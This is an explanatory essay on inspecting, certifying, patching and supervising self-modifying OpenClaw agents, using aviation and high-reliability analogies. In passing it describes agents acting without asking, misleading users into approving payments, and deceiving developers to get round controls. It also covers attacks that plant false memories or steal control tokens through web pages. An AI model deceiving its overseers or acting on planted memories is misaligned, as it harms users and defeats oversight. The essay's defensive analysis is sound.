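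*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "autonomy certificate", somewhat like an aircraft's certificate, that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The five levels are defined by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and switch the agent off.

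The developer would give a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, along with evidence that the agent stays within the claimed level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing a certificate. A new tool or a different setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again. Minor changes could go through a faster review.

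In one proposed test, the agent tries a task without help, then repeats it with increasing help from a user until it succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it asks for. An agent that fails alone but succeeds with a user's approval would get a lower autonomy level, even if in practice it tended to act without asking. A useful certificate would need to test directly whether the agent asks before acting.

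The certificate also assumes that the developer controls the agent's specification. In OpenClaw, users and agents edit the instructions and add skills, so an agent could invalidate its own certificate during a background review while its user is away. The certificate also limits only the agent's autonomy, which doesn't rule out harm. An agent that asks before every payment may still give its user a misleading reason to approve one.

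### Inspecting a copy that has changed itself

An inspector who opened up one user's OpenClaw installation would have much less to go on than an aircraft inspector:

| What the inspector needs | Private aircraft | OpenClaw agent |
|---|---|---|
| A standard to apply | Approved design or proper alteration, and safe condition | The project's own account of expected behaviour, mainly about security |
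| Instructions and tolerances | Manufacturer's manual | Software documentation, with no agreed limits for learned behaviour |
| A history of changes | Entries signed by whoever did the work | Recent copies of learned skills, and whatever else the user has kept |
| Stability between inspections | Mostly wear and recorded repairs | New memories, rules and skills, possibly every day |
| Power to stop unsafe use | Nobody may normally fly it until someone fixes the defects | The user can carry on |

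Even the shared software changes quickly. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that OpenClaw went from 10,000 total code changes in mid-February 2026 to more than 80,000 by 26 August, which averages about 365 a day. For this reason, the security company CertiK limits its *OpenClaw Security Report* to data from before 18 March 2026 and warns that the design of such systems, and the attacks on them, keep changing.

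An audit of the shared software also can't establish how safe each user's copy is. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a test by one user whose version was newer than the one with the audit fixes. The agent could still read, change and delete files outside its folder because the sandbox was off. The model refused one request to create a file there, but the software would not have stopped it. The test covered one installation running a small model, so it is weak evidence about the average user, but it does show that an updated copy can be unsafe because of how someone has set it up.

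Tolerances may be the hardest part to transfer from aviation. A manual can state the correct tightness of a nut because every engine of that type needs the same value. But a shopkeeper may want an agent that refunds small purchases freely, while an accountant may want one that never touches money, so an inspector couldn't hold both agents to the same refund rate. The aviation standard allows an aircraft to depart from its original design if someone has altered it properly. An inspector could similarly check whether the user knowingly authorised each difference from the released agent, and then whether the agent was safe for the user's purpose.

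Answering the second question takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, an inspector would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. At 20 seconds each, these would take almost 17 hours, and the result might no longer hold if the agent learned something new the next morning.

### Inspection when something changes

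Aircraft need sign-off after repairs as well as at the annual inspection. A mechanic who replaces a cylinder, for example, has to approve that work before the next flight. The same rule could apply to agents. The software could compute a fingerprint of the agent's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and each sign-off would apply only to files with that fingerprint. A new skill or wider access to money would cancel the sign-off, but anything on the list of changes users may make freely would not.

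People couldn't do all these inspections. Researchers found roughly 220,000 copies exposed to the internet. If an inspector needs half a day for each agent and works 220 days a year, inspecting every copy once a year would take 500 inspectors, and inspecting them weekly would take 26,000. Few users would pay for half a day of an expert's time every week to look after a free assistant, so most checks would have to be automatic.

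OpenClaw already has a built-in security audit, which correctly warned the user in ClawBeat's example that the sandbox was off. SecurityWeek reports that the founder of the security company Adversa AI has released SecureClaw, a free tool that audits individual installations. Such tools can run on the user's own computer, which avoids sending private files to a stranger. They are good at finding unsafe settings but much less likely to detect that a memory is false, or that an agent has become less cautious after a month of being praised for quick work.

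Behavioural tests would help with this. An inspector can copy the user's agent, connect the copy to imitation accounts, give it a few hundred awkward tasks and then delete it. This avoids a risk of aircraft inspection, where an inspector may take something apart and put it back wrongly. The developer could supply the tests and update them as it learned of new failures, but it should keep some of them secret, because an agent that had learned the answers would pass without being safer.

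The aviation evidence is a reason for caution after an inspector corrects the agent's files. Deleting a harmful rule may also remove something that another skill depended on. The repaired agent could work for a few days without access to payments, much as a pilot might make a test flight close to an airport. This would give the user a chance to discover such a problem while it could do little harm.

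Warnings alone may not be enough. The user in ClawBeat's example ran the tests with the sandbox off even after the built-in audit had flagged this. An aircraft that fails inspection has to stay on the ground, but the rule for agents could be milder, with an agent losing only the powers that the failed test concerns. An agent that failed a payment test could still manage a calendar. A payment company could enforce this by accepting only agents with a current sign-off from an inspector it had approved, which would also make it harder for users to shop around for a lenient inspector.

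The inspector would still need to talk to the user, who may have noticed that the agent has stopped asking questions it used to ask. That would give the inspector a place to start, as a pilot's report of a rough-running engine does for a mechanic.

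## Reporting faults and delivering fixes to many installations

An inspector who finds a fault in one agent can correct that agent, but thousands of others may have the same fault. To correct them all, users have to report problems, an expert has to find the pattern across many reports, someone has to write a fix, and each installation has to receive it. The expert doesn't need control of the equipment, but reporting problems and installing fixes depend on the users who have that control.

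### Separate channels for broken parts and mistakes

The FAA keeps a database of failures, malfunctions and defects reported in US aviation. According to the FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2023), most reports come from airlines, charter companies and repair stations. Private owners and their mechanics may also file reports voluntarily, and anonymously if they prefer. FAA staff look for trends in the database. If a report shows that a design or manufacturing defect has made a part unsafe, the manufacturer must tell the FAA what it has found and what it plans to do, if the FAA asks.

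Voluntary reporting can leave large gaps. A writer for the aviation news publication AIN (2015) searched the database for a problem AIN had covered and found no reports of it. The writer argued that a private operator or an overworked mechanic has "practically zero incentive" to file one. That was a single search, but the FAA also warns that a high number of reports reflects participation and doesn't measure a fleet's reliability.

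The database excludes human error, which is covered by the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run this system since 1976, and it provides a way to warn pilots across airlines. In December 1974, before the system existed, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

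NASA collects aviation safety reports for the FAA because people are reluctant to confess to the agency that can punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names included.

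This protection is limited, because the FAA may learn of the same violation from another source. It can then still find that the reporter broke the rules, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

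NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports, general aviation pilots 16% and mechanics 3%. These percentages don't account for how many people are in each group or how much they fly, but they suggest that a system open to everyone may still get most of its reports from professionals.

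### A cracked wing and a binding order

When an aircraft manufacturer finds a fault, it can publish a service bulletin with instructions for inspection or repair. Private owners can usually treat a bulletin as advice, but an airworthiness directive is binding. According to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when a product has an unsafe condition that probably exists or will develop in others of the same design. Each flight made without complying is a separate violation.

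A directive on light aircraft made by Piper shows how long this can take:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March 1987 | A PA-28-181 used to patrol pipelines lost a wing in Texas after 7,490 flight hours. Cracks had spread from bolt holes in the spar, the wing's main beam. |
| June 1988 | Piper published a bulletin on checking the wings for cracks by eye. |
| 2 August 1993 | Another PA-28-181 lost a wing in Massachusetts after 11,683 hours. Investigators blamed structural overload related to weather, but also found fatigue cracks. |
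| August 1999 | Piper published a second bulletin on visual checks. |
| 4 April 2018 | A PA-28R-201 used for flight training lost a wing in Florida after 7,691 hours. |
| 21 December 2018 | The FAA proposed a directive. |
| 27 March 2020 | Piper published a procedure for finding hidden cracks with electric currents. |
| 3 June 2020 | The FAA revised its proposal after comments and further analysis. |
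| 16 February 2021 | The directive took effect, and owners had 30 days to check their records. |

The FAA's binding directive came almost 34 years after the first accident. The wing's skin and a reinforcing plate hid the cracks where they started, so a visual check could find one only after it had spread into the plate. Piper still asked the FAA to withdraw the directive, arguing that the operator in the 2018 accident had failed to follow existing maintenance requirements. The FAA replied that an operator's failure to notice such an advanced crack strengthened the case for finding cracks earlier.

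The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Piper Aircraft, Inc. Airplanes* (2021) listed models and serial numbers covering 10,881 US aircraft. The FAA estimated that half of them had flown the 5,000 hours that required an owner to check the records. Flight training strains a wing more than private trips do, so owners had to calculate "factored" hours, *F*:

*F* = 100*N* + (*T* − 100*N*) / 17

*T* is the total flight hours and *N* is the number of 100-hour inspections, which the rules require for aircraft used in paid training. An aircraft with 12,100 hours of purely private flying had 712 factored hours, which is under the limit of 5,000, so its bolt holes didn't need inspection. One with 10,600 hours and 55 of the 100-hour inspections had 5,500 + 5,100/17 = 5,800 factored hours, so its owner had to have the bolt holes inspected within another 100 flight hours. An owner with a private pilot certificate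 could check the records without a mechanic. If records were missing, the aircraft had to have the bolt-hole inspection.

The FAA estimated that an inspection would cost $1,045 and that replacing a cracked spar would cost $12,340 per wing. Owners had to send the results to the FAA and Piper within 30 days, whether or not the inspection found a crack. By September 2024, the FAA and Piper had received over 2,800 reports, more than 100 of them with a positive signal. *Airworthiness Directives; Piper Aircraft, Inc. Airplanes* (2024), the FAA's proposal to replace the directive, counted only six cracks among these reports. Many of the other signals probably came from scratches and similar damage, some of which mechanics may have caused by forcing bolts in and out. The FAA had been unable to predict how many aircraft would need an inspection, so the number of reports doesn't show what share of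 owners complied.

The experts also had to correct their own estimate, because later analysis by Piper found that training was much less than 17 times as hard on the wing as private flying. The 2024 proposal would divide private hours by 3 or 2, depending on the aircraft model, so the aircraft with 712 factored hours would have 4,033 or 6,050. It would also require repeated inspections and eventually a new or modified spar. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, welcomed the replacement option because it removed the need for recurring inspections.

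### Fixes for agents

Software developers can move much faster. They typically write a patch (a corrected piece of code), release it in a new version and publish an advisory that names the affected versions. For example, one flaw in OpenClaw let a malicious web page steal the token that controls the agent and then run commands on the user's computer. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told users that every version before 2026.1.29 had the flaw. According to Techzine, version 2026.1.29 came out on 29 January 2026 and fixed two other serious flaws. Researchers publicly disclosed the token-stealing flaw five days later, on 3 February.

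*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. As with aircraft, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger, and OpenClaw has rejected many of them as invalid. The reports also concern security flaws in shared code, so they give developers little information about agents that have learned bad habits.

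Users can ignore an advisory. Automatic updates install fixes without users having to act, but they can deliver a faulty release to everyone overnight. Developers therefore often send an update to a small share of users first.

If a registry delists a harmful skill, nobody else can install it from there, but the copies already on users' computers keep working. To stop those, the agent's software would have to check installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones and disable any that match. This would give the registry power over something a user may rely on, so the software should explain why it disabled a skill and leave the files in place in case the registry has made a mistake.

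### What the law makes developers report

The EU's AI Act requires some AI developers to report incidents to a government, as does SB 53, a California law on frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power.

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Originally 2 August 2026 |
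| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model developer | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | The frontier developer | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

The first duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 for most uses. The other two duties are in force.

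Neither law would do much for OpenClaw users. The OpenClaw project doesn't train frontier models, and a general personal assistant is not normally a high-risk system. SB 53 also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but no others. The closest of these to self-modification is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that had started refunding everyone would fall outside all three duties. These duties are more like the rules for investigating crashes than NASA's system, since an incident like the first crew's near miss at Dulles would usually be too harmless to qualify.

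### How fast users install fixes

The closest measurement of uptake concerns Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked copies that were visible on the internet and lacked the fixes for five known flaws. By 13 February 2026, depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the internet addresses with an outdated version had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that were already out of date.

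These rates probably understate how often users in general upgrade. A home connection can change its address, and an owner may have updated a copy and hidden it from the internet at the same time. People who leave a server exposed may also be less careful than others. Still, some people who needed the fix installed the program only after the fix was released, so a developer also has to stop old versions from spreading.

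*ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March that more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed to the internet and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. These figures describe a single point in time, so they don't show how quickly anyone updated. They also leave out some vulnerable users, because the web-page attack worked even on copies that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on.

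A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose 220,000 installations need a fix and half of those still without it install it every two weeks:

| Weeks since the fix | Installations still exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 220,000 |
| 2 | 110,000 |
| 4 | 55,000 |
| 6 | 27,500 |
| 8 | 13,750 |

If half updated every week instead, about 860 would remain after eight weeks. But new flaws keep appearing. If a serious one appeared every two weeks and users updated at the slower rate, at least 110,000 installations would always lack the newest fix. The real numbers would be higher if some users never update.

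Users now also have less time to install a patch before the flaw is publicly disclosed. *X.js* (2026) studied packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Among security advisories published up to 2018, the median came out 162 days after the patch. By 2021 the gap was 64 days, and recently it has usually been only days. Prompt disclosure lets users know why they should update, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw.

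### Why a fix can miss an agent that has changed

The Piper directive could identify aircraft by model and serial number. Developers can learn much less from the version number of an agent that has changed itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw and similar agents can modify their own code. Even an ordinary update can fail to take effect, because an agent's own copy of a skill overrides the developer's. A corrected version of a faulty skill could therefore arrive and remain unused while the version number shows that the agent is up to date.

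Aviation rules make owners responsible for applying fixes to altered aircraft. A directive applies even if someone has changed the part it concerns, and an owner who can't follow the instructions because of the change must ask the FAA to approve another method. The FAA's position was that a directive still applies even when an earlier alteration removed the part it requires work on (AIN, 2011). This is manageable with a few thousand aircraft and trained mechanics, but most OpenClaw users wouldn't know that a fix had failed to reach their agent, let alone how to propose an alternative.

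The fix also has to last. Members of a working group asked the FAA to what extent an operator must keep an aircraft in the condition a directive requires after completing the work. This is a practical problem for a self-modifying agent, because it could rewrite a corrected skill the next time it learned from a conversation.

Users may never report drift, because they may not recognize it as a fault. Unlike a pilot who notices an engine running roughly, a user whose agent asks fewer questions each week may take the change for an improvement. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the unreasonable refund that preceded the agent's collapse had earned a high rating. The user's suppliers, customers or colleagues may be the ones who notice such a fault, so they should be able to report it too, just as anyone can report to NASA's system. The software could also repeat a few tests every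 month and tell the user, for example, that the agent asked before paying in nine cases out of ten in March but only five in June.

Even a fix that is delivered and works may leave existing damage in place. If an attacker used a flaw to plant a false memory, like the one about refunds in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, patching the flaw prevents the next attack but doesn't remove the memory. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of safety tests, which often measure whether a defence blocked an attack and so can't distinguish "a stopped event from a repaired cause".

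### Component lists, change logs and rollback

A component list would let developers target fixes more precisely than a version number would. It would name the agent's model, software version, permissions and skills, with a fingerprint of each skill's files. An advisory could then apply to any agent with a particular skill, and the software could find matches without the user's help. Since any edit would change a skill's fingerprint, the list should also record which published skill an edited copy came from. The list would help less with faults in memory, since no two users' agents have the same memory.

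For memory, the useful record is a change log that shows when each entry was added and where it came from. Suppose attackers could exploit a flaw from 1 to 20 March. If 40 of an agent's 900 memory entries date from that period, the user can review only those 40. But the agent may have relied on a false entry from March when it wrote a new one in April. The false entry could have influenced every later session, so to be safe, the log would have to mark nearly everything written after 1 March as possibly affected.

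The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the log is incomplete, it would make sense to assume the agent is affected and inspect it, following the Piper directive's rule for missing records.

A full rollback avoids tracing each entry. The user restores the agent's entire persistent state as it was on 28 February but keeps the patched software, because the old program would bring back the flaw. Restoring only part of the state is risky, as Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description showed. But a full rollback also discards everything useful the agent has learned since, and it can't take back an email or a payment. OpenClaw's ten saved copies of each learned skill aren't enough, so the user would need complete backups. Rollback is least suited to drift, which may have no clear starting date.

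A reasonable order would be to disable the affected powers, install the fix, review the suspicious entries and test the agent. The user would do a full rollback only if the agent failed the tests. Users who do little with their agents might prefer to start with the rollback, since they have less to lose.

### What developers would need to see

All of this could require users to share a lot of information. Memory files are the most private part, but even a bare list of skills can reveal that someone has diabetes or is looking for another job.

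Developers need very little of this for known faults. The FAA published the formula, Piper owners did the calculation from their own logbooks, and only the inspection results went back. An agent's software could likewise download a description of the fault, search its own files, and report nothing, or only whether it found and fixed the problem.

Finding an unknown fault takes more data. If a new fault affects 1 in 1,000 of 220,000 agents, 220 users have it. If 1% of them report it, the experts receive about two reports, perhaps one at the model company and one at the OpenClaw project, and may never connect them. If instead 5% of all users volunteered to share the results of monthly behavioural tests, about 11 of the volunteers would have affected agents. Volunteers would share scores on standard tasks, which experts could compare, and could keep their agents' memories private.

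When the scores reveal a problem, someone has to read the files of a few affected agents to find the cause. NASA's arrangement would work better for this than sending everything to the developer, because a separate body could first remove identifying details and combine reports about the model, the software and the skills. Removing those details would be harder than with a pilot's report, since an agent's memory may describe someone who can be identified without a name, such as the only dentist in a small town. The software should therefore show users which entries it would send and let them withhold any they want to keep private, even if they occasionally withhold the entry that caused the fault.

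## Passing decisions to the people who know most

Fault reports and fixes take days or weeks, but a user whose agent is wrongly issuing refunds needs a good decision within minutes. The person best able to make it may be an engineer the user has never met. Some organisations that run hazardous operations address this problem by shifting authority, when trouble starts, from the people with the highest rank to the people who know most about what is going wrong.

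Much of the evidence comes from aircraft carriers. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, in 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work but had few accidents. One of them, Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, got the team aboard two US Navy carriers.

### What the researchers saw on deck

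An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts had expected the crew to follow formal procedure. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they reported that people behaved more like colleagues during flight operations. Events on deck happen too fast for anyone to ask permission up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has the authority and the duty to stop flights when something looks dangerous. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulate one who was right. La Porte and Paula Consolini, who also drew on studies of air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting, likewise wrote in 1991 that the most junior seaman can abort a landing.

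On an aircraft carrier, many people check each step. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and the crew must set four engines to absorb the right force for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as others repeat the settings, and they react almost at once to anything unexpected. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with up to three such losses per million settings. The researchers estimated the rate of serious errors across the fleet at about one per million.

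The sailors can use their authority well because they never stop training. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months, and nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

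### Five principles and a fire that escaped

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) sums up the practices of high-reliability organisations in five principles and illustrates them with a failure. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a controlled fire to clear 300 acres near a mountain called Cerro Grande. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and caused $1 billion of damage.

| Principle | Working practice | What happened at Cerro Grande |
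|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Report small errors and study near misses | Four controlled fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks |
| Reluctance to simplify | Seek different views and recheck early judgements | The crew's leader used a wrong scale, posted online, that underrated the fire's complexity |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what front-line staff are seeing | Officials argued about who would pay for help while the fire grew |
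| Commitment to resilience | Train widely and keep reserves, so that errors stay small | Some of the crew had worked for nearly 30 hours when help arrived |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most about the problem decide | A dispatcher would not send a fresh crew without asking a supervisor |

The crew's leader, Mike Powell, asked the dispatcher for 20 more firefighters at 3 a.m. Powell could see the fire, but the dispatcher, a temporary replacement, had to wait for a supervisor who came in at 7. When the office next answered the phone, at 7:30, staff said they could release the firefighters only after someone declared that the fire had escaped. Powell's side wanted the firefighters there to keep it from escaping. They arrived at 11, eight hours after the first request.

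Breaches of five broad principles are easy to find in a disaster once you know how it ended. The official inquiry into the Cerro Grande fire judged that the decisions had not been unreasonable, given what people knew beforehand. The fire therefore illustrates the principles well, but it is weak evidence that following them prevents accidents.

### Whether culture can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled would sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever its culture and however careful its staff. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is too little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading.

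Perrow's theory also casts doubt on passing decisions to experts. A complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs central control and drilled responses, because there is no time for discussion. Perrow thought no organisation could do both at once. Adding backups may not help either, since each one makes the system more complex.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, found support for this view in the near misses of the US nuclear forces. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an alarm meant to make bases safer nearly sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned it into an order for the fighters to take off. An officer had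 to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories. They note that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated accidentally and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as less complex, has long been very dangerous. They argue that Perrow should have classified particular designs rather than whole industries, because engineers can loosen the coupling in a design. For example, air traffic control is safe partly because ample space between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

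An agent with twenty skills and a year of memories is bound to be complex, but its developer can choose how tightly to couple it to the world. For example, the developer can delay every payment by an hour so that someone has time to cancel it.

Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the carrier research. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then described what those organisations did, which doesn't show that the practices caused the record. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their staff knew nearly everything about the technology, which changed slowly. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission, whereas most companies have customers to serve and deadlines to meet.

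Their most useful objection is that it may be impossible to tell in advance who is fit to decide. Front-line workers who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented an accident and often caused one. The carrier deck avoids this problem because a junior sailor can stop a landing but can't order one, and an aircraft that climbs away from a carrier usually enters nearly empty sky. But at a busy airport, aircraft that aborted a landing have come dangerously close to others taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see the whole situation, so the airport has to design its procedures to make aborting a landing safe.

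The carrier researchers have a partial answer to the charge that they studied easy cases. Rochlin and colleagues describe carriers as the least stable of the organisations they observed, with young crews, constant turnover and strong pressure to fly more. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't answer the criticism about technology. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book that Roberts co-edited, concedes that the original research examined parts of larger organisations that may not have been typical of the whole.

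Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but this doesn't show how much passing decisions to the people who know most improved safety. The figures are totals, not rates, and over the same period the Navy also got better aircraft, angled flight decks and new landing systems. The carrier studies best support a narrow rule that people close to a problem should be able to stop the work without permission, if someone has made sure that stopping is safe. They are weaker evidence for letting the same people decide what to do next.

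### What happened when hospitals copied the idea

Hospitals have tried to adopt the principles deliberately, which should be a better test than studying organisations that were already safe. Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2020), in *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice*, reviewed the research and found that adoption was associated with better outcomes, but the level of evidence was low. Only nine of the 23 articles they included evaluated outcomes. They called for studies with concurrent control groups, meaning similar hospitals that don't adopt the principles over the same period.

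A hospital that starts a programme after an unusually bad year will probably look better the next year whatever it does, so without a comparison group, the improvement doesn't show that the programme worked. Evaluations of large programmes can have this weakness too. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began a programme across its whole health system in 2019, and *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and Essen, 2024) compared results before and after. Scores for safety culture improved, but that doesn't by itself show that fewer patients came to harm. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), which describes an earlier pilot at one veterans' hospital, acknowledges from the start that experts had not agreed on how to apply the principles or on what direct effect they had.

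The health care evidence is encouraging, but it does not justify building an entire safety system for agents on these principles. Hospital staff also share an employer, an advantage that agent users lack.

### When experts and users are strangers

Grabowski and Roberts (1999), in *Risk Mitigation in Virtual Organizations*, examined what happens to high reliability when the people involved have no common employer. A virtual organisation is a temporary alliance of separate organisations that share a task and communicate mainly by computer, such as companies developing an aircraft together or agencies cleaning up an oil spill. Its members depend on one another but keep their own goals, policies and cultures. Risk can move from one member to another unnoticed, and an accident may take a long time to develop.

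An OpenClaw user, the model company, the software project and the authors of the agent's skills form something similar, though they may not think of themselves as an organisation at all. Most of what makes the carrier crew effective is missing:

| Precondition | On a carrier | Between a user and an outside expert | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The crew train one another throughout a voyage | They have probably never met | A ten-minute drill at installation: stop the agent, call for help, restore a copy |
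| Constant communication | Many people follow each landing | The expert hears nothing until something goes wrong | A clear log that a stranger can read quickly |
| Shared goals | Everyone wants the aircraft to land safely | The user wants the work done, and the expert's employer may want to avoid blame | Written terms stating whose interests the expert serves |
| Power to stop work | Anyone on deck has it | The user has it but may not see the danger | An automatic pause |

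Emergency services show that strangers can work together if they agree on roles beforehand. US agencies use the Incident Command System, which divides a response into command, operations, planning, logistics and finance. This lets firefighters who have never met quickly find out who decides what. Fire authorities also publicise which people in other agencies their crews can trust, and encourage firefighters to get to know one another.

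The system works less well in the first few hours. Grabowski and Roberts describe a fire in a Seattle warehouse built against a hillside. Amid confusion about who was responsible for what, a team of four firefighters ran onto the second floor thinking it was the first. The floor collapsed and killed all four. An expert who assumed that a user's agent still matched the released version could make a similar mistake, so the software should show the expert what has changed before they do anything.

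### Handing over one decision and taking it back

Suppose a shopkeeper's OpenClaw agent answers customers' emails and can refund purchases. It usually makes about two refunds a day, but one evening it makes five in an hour. The shopkeeper has signed up for an on-call service, run by the software project or by a company that supports its users.

The fifth refund triggers the handover. The software pauses the agent's access to payments and alerts the shopkeeper, without waiting for proof of harm or for the agent to ask for help. Waiting for proof was the mistake in the dispatch office's rule at Cerro Grande. The shopkeeper, an employee or a customer could trigger the same pause by reporting a problem.

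The people who can pause an AI system don't need to know what is wrong with it, as long as the pause is safe. Pausing a refund system overnight is safe because customers can wait until morning for their money. Stopping an AI travel agent after it has cancelled one flight but before it has booked another would be less safe. Developers should therefore define a safe stopping point for each kind of task, such as after the current step has been completed or undone.

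The shopkeeper then asks for help. The fault could be in the model, the software, a skill or a memory, and few users could tell which, so one service should take every call. Whoever answers stays in charge of the case until it ends, even if specialists from other organisations join. Otherwise, each organisation might assume that another was dealing with it.

At first, the expert sees only the agent's components, its recent changes and a list of the refunds without customers' names. The log shows that the agent stored a new memory that afternoon that the shop refunds late deliveries without checking them. The expert suspects that this memory caused the refunds. The shopkeeper confirms that the memory is false, because the shopkeeper made that offer only once, to a customer whose parcel the courier had lost.

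The expert may quarantine the memory, disable a skill or restore a saved copy. These actions reduce what the agent can do or return it to an earlier state. The expert may not send payments, write to customers or give the agent new permissions. Restoring a saved copy also discards anything useful the agent has learned since, so the shopkeeper should approve it first. The software records each action and ends the expert's access after two hours unless the shopkeeper extends it.

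To hand control back, the expert explains what changed, and the agent answers a few test emails about late deliveries. The shopkeeper then decides when to turn payments back on, perhaps with a limit of $50 a day for the first week. That decision belongs to the shopkeeper because the expert doesn't know how a night without refunds would affect the shop.

The shopkeeper should also keep watching the agent while the expert works. At Cerro Grande, a renowned firefighter called Paul Gleason eventually took charge. Weick and Sutcliffe suggest, as a remote possibility, that others paid less attention because they assumed Gleason would spot any problem. A user with no technical knowledge could easily defer too much to the expert, even about their own business.

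### Delay, cost and privacy

A pause makes waiting less dangerous, but someone still has to answer the call. Keeping one expert available at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. If each of 220,000 installations needed help once a year, the service would get about 600 calls a day. If each call took an hour and each expert handled six a day, the service would need about 100 experts on duty every day.

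The calls wouldn't arrive evenly, either. If a faulty release affected 5% of installations in one night, 11,000 users might call at once, and the same 100 experts would take 18 days to help them all. When many agents share a fault, a pause and a fix that reaches everyone serve users better than personal help, which makes more sense for faults that depend on what one agent has learned.

At $100 an hour, a one-hour call each month would cost $1,200 a year, which few people would pay to support a free assistant. Charging by the hour also discourages users from calling early, while the problem is still small. Gleason's advice after the fire was to "Do the money thing later", but an on-call service could settle payment beforehand with a subscription that included a few calls.

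An AI model could make the first decision within seconds and at much lower cost, and pass difficult cases to a person. It would need strict limits, because an attacker who found a way to fool it could reach many agents through it.

Privacy may rule out a handover. A lawyer may not be free to show an outsider what an agent remembers about clients, and a shop's customers have not agreed to let a stranger read their emails. The expert could still talk the user through the checks without seeing the files, but that would be slower and depend on the user describing the files accurately. Criminals could also pose as experts offering remote help. The software should accept help only after the user has asked for it, and only from someone whose identity it can verify.

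For some users, the sensible choice will be to leave the agent off until morning and restore last week's copy. They would lose what the agent has learned since then, but they wouldn't have to pay an expert or show anyone their files.

### Specialists who can speak up

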